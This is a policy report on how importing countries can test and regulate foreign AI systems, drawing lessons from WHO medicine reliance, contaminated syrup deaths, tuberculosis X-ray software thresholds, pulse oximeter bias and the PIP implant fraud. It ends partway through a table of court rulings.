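Such a requirement can change behaviour quickly. In 2005, medical journal editors made registration a condition for publishing trials, and registrations on the main US database tripled within two years. But registering a trial is much easier than auditing an AI system, and medicine already had people who could run trials.

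Donor-funded audits could also leave a country with little ability to test AI itself. Pritchett and colleagues describe how aid agencies create parallel units to protect their projects from a weak public administration. The projects may succeed without the administration improving. A funder that flew in a foreign auditor for every system would get its reports, but the ministry would still be unable to test the next version. To build lasting capacity, the audit contract would have to pay for local staff and let them keep the test cases and software.

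Paid assessments also need to have consequences for developers. In the 13 assessments Eticas carried out with Germany's development agency, developers willingly shared their code and data. But those who fixed every fault did not receive a certificate, an advantage in public tenders or better access to funding.

Adan and colleagues argue that part of what importing states lack is control, and that more resources on the same terms would not close the gap. They cite a 2024 UN Development Programme estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. This suggests that the continent has more skilled people than the number of tests it produces implies. But the estimate covers AI work in general, and training a model takes far more computing power than testing one with questions.

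Computing is a minor cost in a ministry's basic tests. At 4 cents per patient, the rate in the Nairobi trial, running 1,050 cases would cost about $42 in fees, while having two clinicians mark each case would take about 175 hours of staff time. A lack of computing therefore cannot explain why nobody has run such a test, although a supplier's refusal to grant access might.

Control matters more when testers want to examine a model's inner workings or repeat a test over several years. Adan and colleagues found that one African benchmark team had to combine short-term resources from five sources, applying to each separately. Researchers who probe a company's model may also lose their accounts or face legal threats, so some have called for legal protection. Adan and colleagues recommend that developers offer multi-year access, and that every participant in a joint exercise run at least part of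 it with the right to publish.

The lack of a legal duty to test AI cannot fully explain the shortage of people who can do it, because several governments built institutes without one. Britain, Japan and Canada all created the capacity first and put off the obligations. Schwab and colleagues found 23 provisions that set up institutes, toolkits or similar arrangements without requiring anyone to test anything.

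A legal duty to audit AI may also achieve little on its own. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one. Some of the others may have decided that the law did not apply to their software. The city has plenty of auditors and money, so weak enforcement and a narrow definition of the software covered are more likely explanations than a shortage of either.

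Brazil's courts offer a chance to test whether importing countries do little auditing because no law requires it. According to Schwab and colleagues, the binding 2025 resolution that lets judges draft with generative AI also requires audits of the impact assessments for court systems. If the lack of a legal duty was the problem, audits should become more common in the courts than in Brazilian hospitals or welfare offices without a similar rule. If the courts only fill in forms, the problem is more likely to be staff, money or enforcement.

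Small tests of a ministry's own tools need little equipment and few specialists, so the more likely obstacle seems to be the lack of a budget and of an official responsible for testing. Control over access matters more for testing frontier models before release, because even Britain's well-funded institute depends on developers and the US government. No one has compared the four remedies directly. A funder could start by paying for permanent testers in some ministries and offering only training to others, then after two years count how many systems each group had tested and retested.

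### When the supplier trains the regulator or pays for the test

A ministry with no budget for testing may welcome help from the company that supplies its model. The company knows the model best, and may be the only one offering help. Accepting it risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribes or threats. Adan and colleagues cite work by Meredith Whittaker, a technology researcher, who argues that people who rely on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose future access.

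There is strong evidence from outside AI that it matters who pays auditors. In Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

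The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement may have come partly from the repeat measurements and not just from the new way of paying. An AI regulator would want both, and could collect a fee from every supplier, choose the evaluators itself and have a second team rerun some of the cases. The second team would need the same version of the model, so it would have to start before the supplier retired that version.

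Free credits are a subtler form of dependence than a fee, but the supplier can decline to renew them. Evaluators who use them can still publish results that reflect badly on the supplier, and Adan and colleagues do not show that any team changed its findings. A ministry that accepts credits could at least set aside enough of its own money to repeat the most important tests without them.

A course run by an AI company might teach officials useful skills, such as writing good prompts and using the company's test software. It is less likely to teach them to look for faults the company has overlooked, or to compare its model with a competitor's. In Rwanda, where Anthropic trains government developers under the agreement signed in February, the government could reduce this risk by having a university or another country's institute train the people who test the systems.

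The choice of benchmark can also favour the supplier. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that services funded by the partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation may be tested against benchmarks developed by Anthropic. A company's benchmark may be good, but it probably leaves out questions its developers did not think of. A few hundred cases written by local clinicians would give a ministry an independent check.

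An evaluation supported by a supplier can still produce results unfavourable to that supplier. The randomised trial in Nairobi used credits from OpenAI, yet its authors reported no clear benefit to patients. Public institutions and donors also have a stake in the results, since they want their projects to succeed. Eticas audited a national system that matched job seekers with vacancies in a Latin American country, using records from 2018 to 2020 on more than 25,000 people. The report was never released, and neither was the report on its audit of the child-welfare system. Requiring funders to pay for audits would therefore not be enough if they could also suppress the results.

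Medical research has partly solved this problem by making scientists register in advance what they will measure. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, in which 57% reported a benefit before registration became mandatory and 8% did afterwards. Other changes in medicine may have contributed, but the drop suggests that researchers could previously choose the results that looked best. Before a supplier hands over a system, a ministry could likewise publish its main measure, its pass mark and the date it will release the results.

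## How do countries check imported medicines they cannot test themselves?

Medicines regulators were short of skilled staff long before anyone needed to test AI. Uganda's register of approved medicines listed 3,130 products in 2012, 96% of them imported, according to *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda*. India supplied 60% of the imports. To review every imported product from scratch, Uganda would have needed chemists to study how each factory made its product, doctors to read the clinical trials and inspectors to visit plants on several continents.

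The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a system that lets countries that cannot test imported medicines use work done elsewhere, a practice called reliance. It rates national regulators, lists those whose judgement others can trust, assesses some products itself and passes confidential reports between regulators. The importing country still makes the final decision on a licence.

### Rating the regulators

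The WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool covers nine regulatory functions, such as licensing products, inspecting factories, testing samples and monitoring side effects. A regulator can score itself first, and a WHO team may then carry out a formal assessment. The regulator receives a maturity level and a plan for closing the gaps. Slides from the WHO define the four levels:

| Level | State of the regulatory system |
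|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements exist |
| 2 | Still evolving; performs essential functions only in part |
| 3 | Stable, well-functioning and integrated |
| 4 | Advanced and continuously improving |

A country below level 3 can still ensure the quality of its medicines by relying on regulators at level 3 or 4. Each rating covers only certain products. WHO's *List of transitional WLAs* puts Tanzania at level 3 for medicines and Viet Nam at level 3 for vaccines, so Viet Nam's rating does not cover how it regulates antibiotics.

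According to WHO's annual report *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), 19 countries were at maturity level 3 or 4 in December 2025. The WHO (2026) announced in April that Kazakhstan had reached level 3, and Mozambique followed in August, so the total is now at least 21. Ten of these countries are in Africa. They are listed in allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026), and do not include Kenya, Uganda or The Gambia.

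The total of 21 excludes most wealthy countries, whose regulators the WHO recognises by another route. With them included, at least 64 of the WHO's 194 member states have a regulator that meets the standard. WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) reports that 70% of countries have weak or inadequate systems.

To become a WHO-Listed Authority, a regulator has to meet the WHO's benchmarking requirements and pass an evaluation of how it performs in practice. The status replaces an older label, "stringent regulatory authority", which depended largely on ties to an international standards body dominated by wealthy countries. By the end of 2025 the WHO had listed 41 authorities in 38 countries. BioSpectrum Asia's *Australia and Indonesia achieve WHO Listed Authority status in medical products regulation* reports that Indonesia's was the first stand-alone agency from a middle-income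 country on the list.

### Products that the WHO assesses itself

Since 1987 the WHO has also assessed individual products, mainly for international buyers such as UNICEF and the Global Fund. In this process, called prequalification, assessors study the manufacturer's file and inspectors check the factory. Inspectors carried out 186 inspections in 2025, 135 of them on site, and nearly 1,750 products now have prequalification or an emergency listing. The WHO does a shorter review when a trusted regulator has already approved a product, which cuts the average time to prequalification from 17 months to six, according to GHTC's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations*.

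Prequalified medicines appear to be much better than others. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified samples failed laboratory tests, compared with 29 of 48 other samples. Prequalification may not account for the whole gap, because companies that volunteer for WHO inspection were probably more careful to begin with. But buyers can still use the label to choose a safe product, whatever the cause of the gap.

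### One drug's route from Europe to Zambia

Lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, is injected every six months to prevent HIV infection. Its route to African patients is an example of the WHO's collaborative registration procedure, which Santos (2026) describes step by step in *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) acted as the reference authority and assessed the drug in the first nine months of 2025. It used a programme called EU-Medicines for all, which evaluates products for use outside the European Union and gives a scientific opinion on them. Experts from the WHO and from regulators in the countries concerned can take part. After a positive opinion, the WHO collected the European reports, and Gilead applied for licences in African countries. A regulator that agrees to use the procedure receives four things:

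| Document | Who supplies it | What the regulator uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Full application file | The company | To see exactly what the company wants to sell |
| Assessment reports, with nothing blacked out | EMA, through the WHO | To follow the reasoning on benefits, risks and quality |
| Inspection reports, also complete | EMA, through the WHO | To judge the factories without visiting them |
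| Quality summary | The company, after EMA has validated it | To confirm that the product is the same |

The last check, that the two products match, matters most, because a European report on a tablet from one factory is little help in judging a tablet made elsewhere with different ingredients. Once the regulator is satisfied of this, it can rely on the European scientific assessment, the factory inspections and any laboratory tests. It still has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for its own population and whether the label and storage instructions suit local conditions.

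The regulator has 90 working days to decide. When the company later changes the product, for example by moving production, the regulator can use the reference authority's assessment of the change and has 30 working days to decide.

Zambia licensed lenacapavir on 4 November 2025, after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe on 19 November, after 18. Botswana, Malawi, Rwanda and Tanzania also approved it before the end of the year. By contrast, Gilead applied in South Africa in March, while the European assessment was still under way, and the regulator there approved the drug at the end of October, only days before Zambia did. Reliance saved Zambia's assessors months of work, although it did not get the drug to Zambia sooner than a full national review in a well-staffed agency would have.

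### How much time does reliance save?

Zimbabwe has the most detailed published figures. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* (Murombedzi, Chirinda and colleagues, 2023) describes how its regulator licensed two products that prevent HIV, a vaginal ring containing dapivirine and an injection of cabotegravir. The lenacapavir figure in the table comes from Santos.

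| Medicines licensed in Zimbabwe | Time from application to licence |
|---|---|
| Medians for 2003 to 2015 | 516 to 1,673 days |
| New active substances, median for 2019 | 473 days |
| Dapivirine ring, 2021, with reliance | 133 days |
| Cabotegravir injection, 2022, with reliance | 159 days |
| Lenacapavir, 2025, with reliance | 18 working days |

The ring and the injection were each licensed in about a third of the 2019 median time or less. Reliance was only part of the reason. Women in Zimbabwe had taken part in the trials of both products, so the regulator had already examined how the manufacturers made them and had received reports of side effects for years. Both were also urgently needed, and officials may have moved them up the queue. The paper was partly written by people who work with or for the regulator, but the dates of the two licences are easy to check.

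A licence is also only the last stage of a long process. The ring's developer applied to EMA in 2017, received a positive opinion in July 2020 and then obtained WHO prequalification. It did not apply in Zimbabwe until February 2021, seven months after the European opinion, a gap longer than Zimbabwe's whole review. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* found that products bought by UN agencies typically go through three registrations or reviews in a row, by a first regulator, the WHO and the importing country. Reliance shortens the later reviews, but a company can still lose time between them.

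Lenacapavir's review was exceptionally fast. For all products that followed the same route, Santos reports yearly median review times of 76 to 131 working days from 2021 to 2025, including the time companies took to answer questions. The 2025 median was 111 working days, or about five months. In a survey that Santos cites, most regulators said the WHO's procedure saved them about 180 days per product.

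Relying on another authority's assessment can save even more time when a company changes a medicine already on the market. In WHO-supported pilots, regulators that did this approved most changes within six months, while the usual process can take several years. While it waits for approval, a company may have to keep making the old version for some countries, which raises the risk of a shortage.

These arrangements cover only a small part of the market. Regulators issued 198 licences through the WHO's collaborative procedures in 2025, and 1,712 since the procedures began in 2013. About 70 authorities take part, so they averaged fewer than three licences each in 2025. These totals exclude cases where countries relied on foreign decisions without going through the WHO, as Zimbabwe did for cabotegravir.

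### Sharing the work with neighbours

A country can rely on a wealthier country's regulator only if that regulator has assessed the product. Many of the medicines African patients take are generics from Asian factories that no European authority has assessed. In Uganda's 2012 register, only about a fifth of products came from countries that had well-established regulators or belonged to an international inspection scheme. Groups of neighbouring countries have therefore pooled their assessors.

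Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started ZAZIBONA, a scheme for reviewing medicines jointly, in 2013. It is now open to all 16 members of the Southern African Development Community. Regulators divide up the review of each application, discuss it together and recommend whether members should license the product. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* reports that they had considered 289 products by October 2019, 95% of them generics. Of the 203 cases they had closed, 56% ended in a positive recommendation and 20% in a negative one, and companies withdrew the other 24%.

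*Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* found that ZAZIBONA's median time to a recommendation was 12 months by December 2021. Some members took much longer on their own. *Evaluation of the Performance of the South Africa Regulatory Agency* found that South Africa's median approval time for new medicines between 2015 and 2018 was more than four years, almost five times ZAZIBONA's target of 330 days.

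Delays tend to come after the scientists have agreed. ZAZIBONA is not a legal authority, so each country has to issue its own licence. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices* notes that member countries also send a company questions about the same product at different times. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* reports a survey of research-based drug companies, in which none had received a joint assessment report on time and members varied in how they followed up the recommendations. Those companies make few of the products ZAZIBONA reviews, so generic manufacturers may have had a different experience.

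The East African Community has a similar programme, which also covers safety monitoring and joint inspections of factories, as well as inspections of clinical trials. According to WHO figures, it recommended 24 products in 2025 and has recommended 158 since 2015. ZAZIBONA recommended 12 in 2025 and has recommended 211 since 2013. Neither scheme has averaged more than about 16 recommendations a year, whereas a single national register can contain thousands of products.

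African governments want to coordinate these regional programmes through one continental body, the African Medicines Agency. The African Union adopted the agency's treaty in 2019, and the agency began work in Kigali in October 2025 (allAfrica, *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape*, 2026). Nigeria recently became the 34th of the African Union's 55 members to ratify the treaty (Obinna, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*, 2026).

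The African Medicines Agency is still setting up its basic structures. It inaugurated its technical committees on 26 October 2026. The next day it opened two hubs, one to coordinate training for regulators and the other to help local manufacturers bring products to market (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali*, 2026). Before the agency opened, a continental pilot had assessed and recommended 12 products. Its director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, wrote in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that the aim is to end separate procedures in every country without replacing national regulators. The agency could therefore face the same delay as ZAZIBONA, with a quick joint opinion followed by dozens of national decisions.

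### The syrups that killed children

The WHO estimates that one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries may be substandard or falsified. A substandard medicine is a genuine product that fails to meet its quality standards. A medicine is falsified if someone has deliberately misrepresented what it is or who made it. In 2025 the WHO received reports of 1,031 incidents involving 3,255 suspect products. It warns against using those reports to estimate how common bad medicines are, because countries that test more find more. A country with no laboratory may report no incidents.

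The worst recent failures involved syrups for children. Manufacturers often dissolve a syrup's active ingredient in propylene glycol or glycerine. Diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol are cheap industrial liquids that look and taste similar, and both can destroy a child's kidneys. They get into medicines when a supplier sells contaminated solvent or substitutes one of these liquids for the solvent.

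| Outbreak | Children who died | Where the syrup was made | Missing checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gambia, 2022 | At least 70 | India, for export only | No government test before export; no laboratory in The Gambia that could test it |
| Indonesia, 2022 | More than 200 | Indonesia | At least one manufacturer did not test its solvent |
| Uzbekistan, 2022–2023 | 68 | India | Officials allegedly took a bribe to skip the compulsory test |
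| India, 2025 | At least 20 | India | No compulsory government test of syrups for the home market |

Any manufacturer can catch this contamination by testing each delivery of solvent. Indonesian prosecutors said the company Afi Farma had relied on its supplier's certificates instead. The batches it used as propylene glycol were almost entirely ethylene glycol. These syrups were made in Indonesia, so a foreign regulator's weaknesses cannot explain what happened. Three years later, Indonesia's regulator became a WHO-Listed Authority.

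The next check should come from the exporting country. India had licensed Maiden Pharmaceuticals, the manufacturer of the Gambian syrups, to make them only for export, so Indian doctors had no chance to notice a problem in their patients. When the deaths became public, India's health ministry said that importing countries usually test such products before releasing them, but The Gambia had no laboratory that could. Each government's controls depended on a test that the other did not carry out. Maiden denied wrongdoing, and India said its tests of the company's samples found no contamination. Laboratories working for the WHO did find contamination in the syrups from The Gambia.

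Under a WHO scheme that dates from 1969, the exporting country's regulator certifies whether it has licensed a medicine and whether companies may sell it in that country. If the certificate lists the medicine as export only, the importer can ask why. But the certificate covers the product in general, so it cannot show that a particular batch is uncontaminated.

Uzbekistan did require a test on arrival. Prosecutors said the head of the company distributing the syrup, made by India's Marion Biotech, had paid officials about $33,000 to avoid the test. A court convicted 23 people in 2024. Unlike the Gambia, Uzbekistan had the rule and the laboratory, but its officials did not apply the rule honestly.

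The last safeguard is to notice the harm and recall the product. Gambian doctors saw a rise in kidney failure among young children by July 2022, and the WHO issued a global alert on 5 October. Hospitals had to recognise an unusual pattern, suspect a medicine, find the bottles of syrup in people's homes and send samples abroad, and families could go on using the syrup in the meantime.

Both governments then tightened their controls. From June 2023 India required exporters to have cough syrups tested in an approved laboratory before shipment. The Gambia, which had no laboratory of its own, hired a private firm to inspect and sample medicines in India before they left. But India's new rule did not cover syrups sold in India. Tomas (2025), in *India Mourns as 14 Children Fall Victim to Toxic Cough Syrup*, reported that children in the state of Madhya Pradesh died in October 2025 after taking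 Coldrif, a cough syrup that contained diethylene glycol. The toll reached at least 20.

India limited cough-syrup sales to licensed pharmacies in June 2026, after police arrested the owner of a company under investigation over the deaths of children who had taken cough syrup, according to Ensegundos' *Los jarabes para la tos que han matado 20 niños* (2026). The measure mainly affects villages. It restricts who can sell the syrup, but a licensed pharmacist cannot detect toxic diethylene glycol by looking at a sealed bottle. In *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability*, Goyal and Raju (2026) investigated three Indian manufacturers and blamed legal loopholes and regulatory failures for a pattern of toxic medicines and delayed accountability.

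None of these deaths resulted from a mistaken European or WHO assessment. Prequalification concentrates on products that international agencies buy, such as vaccines and treatments for HIV and malaria. These products do not usually include the cheap cough syrup sold in pharmacies. An assessment before licensing also examines how a company plans to make a product, so it cannot detect contaminated solvent delivered years later. Relying on another regulator's report can free staff to test medicines on sale, but it cannot replace those tests.

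### The argument over reliance

Few regulators dispute that reliance saves work. *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* reports that before ZAZIBONA, its members struggled with large backlogs, had trouble keeping staff and lacked the expertise to assess some kinds of product. If a regulator with a handful of assessors doesn't use EMA's report on a new HIV drug, the application may sit in a queue for years. That delay harms patients, although nobody records it as a regulatory error.

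Critics worry that a country that relies on another country's decision about a medicine also adopts the priorities behind it. In 1999, for example, a manufacturer withdrew its vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea, from the United States because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 infants. Few American children died of rotavirus, so the decision made sense there. But in poor countries the disease was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, and the vaccine might have saved far more lives than its side effect would have taken. After the American withdrawal, few governments would have wanted to use it.

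The EU-Medicines for all programme partly addresses this problem because it assesses a product for the countries that will use it and invites their experts to take part. The dapivirine ring shows that this approach can work. In its main trials, the ring reduced women's risk of HIV by only about 30%, though it protected those who used it regularly more. EMA gave a positive opinion for countries where many women have few other options. In the United States, the developer withdrew its application in December 2021 after the regulator indicated that approval was unlikely. Zimbabwe had already become the first country to license the ring, relying on the European opinion, the WHO's assessment and its own knowledge from local trials.

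The choice of which products to assess is harder to correct. The WHO department that runs prequalification receives money from the Gates Foundation, the Global Fund and the vaccine alliance Gavi, among others, and it assesses many of the products that these organisations buy or pay for. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means that relying on WHO's assessments works best for diseases that interest donors. Regional schemes fill some of the gap because their members can assess the ordinary generics that their own patients use.

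Reliance can also spread mistakes. If 20 countries rely on one report, they can all repeat an error that one of them might have caught in a separate review. But 20 hurried reviews by overstretched staff would contain many errors of their own. A regulator in the WHO's procedure also receives the full reasoning and can reject it. How often regulators do so is a better test of their independence than the number of licences they issue, but the WHO's annual report does not give that figure.

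An error that affects only some populations may take longer to detect. Doctors and patients reported 3.2 million suspected side effects to the WHO's global database in 2025, but only about 82,000, or 2.6%, came from the WHO's African region, which has roughly 15% of the world's people. If a drug caused a problem mainly in people who also had malaria, the reports might be too few to reveal it quickly. A country that relies on a foreign assessment needs good monitoring of its own, since the reference authority mostly receives reports about patients elsewhere.

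The effect on local skill is the least certain part of the debate. Assessors learn by working through difficult files, and those who only confirm that two products match may never learn to judge a new one. Supporters reply that staff can learn from reading a complete European report. Zimbabwe's assessors also joined WHO assessments and inspections, and ZAZIBONA held 16 training sessions in its first six years. Joint review probably teaches more than reading someone else's conclusion, because each country must do part of the work and defend it to the others.

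Training alone does not keep staff, however. Murombedzi and colleagues report high turnover at Zimbabwe's regulator and those of neighbouring countries, and blame low pay and a lack of career prospects across the profession. A skilled assessor may leave for a drug company whether or not the agency relies on other regulators' assessments. The WHO's regulation and prequalification department, whose reports national regulators use, also lost 35 experienced staff in 2025, a year of deep cuts in foreign aid. Countries that had kept some of their own assessors were better able to continue reviewing medicines if the WHO's reports came late.

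## What do imported medical devices add to the lesson from medicines?

A clinic can use most medicines safely if it stores them properly and gives the right dose. A medical device also needs suitable electricity, spare parts, and people trained to use and repair it, and its readings may be less accurate for some patients than for others. A foreign regulator can examine the device's design, but not the wiring, staff or patients of the hospitals that will use it. A country that relies on a foreign approval therefore has more left to check for a device than for a medicine. Some imported devices already contain AI, such as the software that tuberculosis programmes in Africa and Asia use to read chest X-rays.

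### Equipment that hospitals cannot use

Surveys of Ethiopian hospitals show how much equipment can stand idle. *Availability and utilization of medical devices in Jimma zone hospitals, Southwest Ethiopia* found that 34.9% of devices did not work and were not in use, close to the 40% often quoted for developing countries. Hospitals had ended up with poor equipment by buying from the lowest bidder, and staff lacked training. A newer survey of large specialised hospitals in the Amhara region, *The availability and functionality of medical equipment*, found almost 26% out of order. The share ranged from 13.9% to 43.9% across hospitals, which suggests that a hospital's management matters as well as the country's wealth.

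Equipment can also be useless even when it works. *A framework for the management of donated medical devices* describes abandoned donations at every hospital the researchers visited in Ghana. Some oxygen concentrators did not match the local electricity supply. One laboratory had a chemistry analyser that nobody knew how to operate, though it had more capacity than the one in use. Medical missions had left devices behind without checking whether the hospital had the money or staff to run them.

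Broader estimates are worse. *Medical equipment in the global south* estimates that 40% to 70% of hospital equipment in low- and middle-income countries is out of order. According to *How to improve regulatory practices for refurbished medical devices*, only 10% to 30% of donated equipment ever goes into use, and in some countries donors provide or pay for nearly 80% of all equipment.

These figures cannot all describe the same hospitals. If 80% of a hospital's equipment came from donors and 30% of that worked, at most 44% of the total could work, even if all the other equipment did. The Ethiopian surveys found 65% to 74% working. Those hospitals may have received fewer donations, or their inventories may have left out devices that staff had put in storage. Either way, a ministry that counts the devices delivered to its clinics, or the AI licences it has bought, will overstate what the clinics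 can use.

### Software that reads chest X-rays

Tuberculosis screening programmes take X-rays of large numbers of people to decide who needs a laboratory test, often in places with few radiologists. Computer-aided detection software gives each X-ray a score, for example from 0 to 100. The programme chooses a threshold and tests the sputum of everyone who scores above it.

WHO (2021) conditionally recommended allowing screening programmes to use software instead of a human reader to check chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. The evidence was of low certainty and came from three products. WHO later invited more manufacturers to submit their software, and FIND, a Geneva-based diagnostics organisation, tested it independently. Six products met the standard, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). A ministry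 therefore does not have to find out whether a product can detect tuberculosis at all, but it still has to choose a threshold.

The right threshold can change with a software update. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, compared three versions of CAD4TB, a Dutch product:

| Version | Median score | People with tuberculosis flagged at threshold 40 | People without it correctly left unflagged at threshold 40 | Threshold that came closest to a radiologist's detection rate |
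|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 40 |
| 6 | 35 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 47 |
| 7 | 11 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 20 |

The three versions were about equally good at telling sick people from healthy ones, with an AUC between 0.78 and 0.80, but the scoring scale changed. A clinic that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 40 would have found 67 of every 100 people with tuberculosis instead of 89. It would also have sent far fewer samples to the laboratory, so staff might have thought the update was an improvement.

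Refusing updates is also risky. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested old and new versions of CAD4TB and a rival, qXR, on 12,890 X-rays. The newer versions were significantly more accurate.

Thresholds also vary by setting and product. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* reports that programmes in South Africa and Bangladesh found that the ideal threshold differed between settings. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* reports a South African test of 12 products on 774 people. The best product had an AUC near 0.9, the weakest were below 0.8, and thresholds differed widely between products.

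Two clinics in the same city may even need different settings. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* found that most products performed worse on people who had previously had tuberculosis, which can change how the lungs look on an X-ray. The performance of some products also varied with the make of X-ray machine.

### Setting a threshold in Manila

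The toolkit from the WHO's research programme on tropical diseases, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, requires a full research study, which many screening programmes cannot manage. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker method. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières used it with version 7 of CAD4TB in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, where an X-ray truck visited different neighbourhoods.

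Between May and October 2022, the team's radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran all 641 people's X-rays through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of about 27 would refer as many people as the radiologists had. The team chose a lower threshold of 25 to miss fewer cases at the start.

The team then had to keep referrals within the laboratory's capacity. The laboratory could handle 30 samples a day from the software's referrals, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks, the software referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%). The team therefore raised the threshold to 28, at which the software would have referred 29 of them. The team also bought two more testing machines over time and hired technicians.

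After nearly eight months, the team had enough results to see what a higher threshold would cost:

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Cases missed compared with 28 | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – | 6.5 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 (2%) | 5.5 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 (8%) | 4.0 |
| 60 (manufacturer's recommendation) | 639 | 252 | 88 (26%) | 2.5 |

The team accepted raising the threshold from 28 to 32, which would save 402 tests but miss seven cases, or one case for every 57 tests saved. At the manufacturer's threshold of 60, the programme would have missed one case for every 18 tests saved, and a quarter of all the cases in the table. The paper's discussion gives 15.5%, but that covers only the step from 50 to 60. Over the whole year, the programme screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

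The table cannot show how many people with tuberculosis the software missed. People who scored below the threshold had a sputum test only if they reported symptoms, and in a national survey 26% of Filipinos with the disease had no symptoms. About 5,400 people scored below the threshold while it was set at 28. If just 1% of them had tuberculosis, the software would have missed about 54 cases and caught 392, or 88% of the total. Testing a random sample of low scorers would show how many were missed, but it would use scarce laboratory capacity.

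Even so, a health ministry could use this method. The team needed several hundred stored X-rays, a count of the tests its laboratory could run, and regular reviews of the results. It did not need access to the software's inner workings. A laboratory test could check each referral, whereas experts usually have to mark a language model's answers.

### Oximeters that read too high in darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and many devices overstate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. If a child's true level is 88% and the screen shows 92%, a nurse may not give oxygen. Software that uses the reading, such as Brazil's Robot Laura, also takes in the error.

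Approval tests missed the fault because they included so few of the people it affects. Under 2013 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to MedTech Dive, a manufacturer could test a device on ten people, at least two of them with dark skin. If a device was exactly right for eight people and read three points too high for the two with dark skin, its average error would be 0.6 points, which looks excellent. Hospitals in a country where most patients have dark skin could therefore buy an approved device that its maker had tested on only two people like their patients.

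The first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Regulators paid more attention after a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cited in Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. The study compared finger readings with measurements from arterial blood and found that oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A hospital that already takes arterial blood samples could make the same comparison from its own records.

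The official response has been slow. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* lists a public warning in 2021, two funded studies and an expert meeting in 2022, a discussion paper in 2023, another meeting in 2024 and draft guidance in January 2025. The draft asks manufacturers to test their devices on at least 150 people across the range of skin tones. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters as work "under construction" rather than among the year's priorities.

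Some researchers who welcome the draft warn that it could cause unintended harm unless the FDA refines it. A more expensive test might, for instance, raise the price of a device that poor hospitals need in large numbers. Older oximeters also remain in use, and a rule for future approvals would not correct them.

### One certificate and hundreds of thousands of implants

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices. One of them, Germany's TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in 1997 and renewed the approval several times. These approvals allowed PIP to put the European CE mark on its breast implants.

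From October 2002, PIP filled many of its breast implants with a cheaper, unauthorised silicone gel. The implants could rupture early, and the gel could cause inflammation. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, the implants had reached some 300,000 women in 65 countries, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*, or more than 400,000 women in 68 countries, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

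TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between 1997 and January 2010 and found no breach of the rules, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès* reports. But PIP's purchasing records contained a clue. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, noted in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined.

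PIP hid its purchases of the unauthorised gel but did not falsify the figures for the approved gel, and the auditors checked the purchasing department. PIP's staff concealed the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit or a call to the approved gel's supplier would have exposed it.

The courts took years to decide whether TÜV was responsible:

| Date | Court | Decision |
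|---|---|---|
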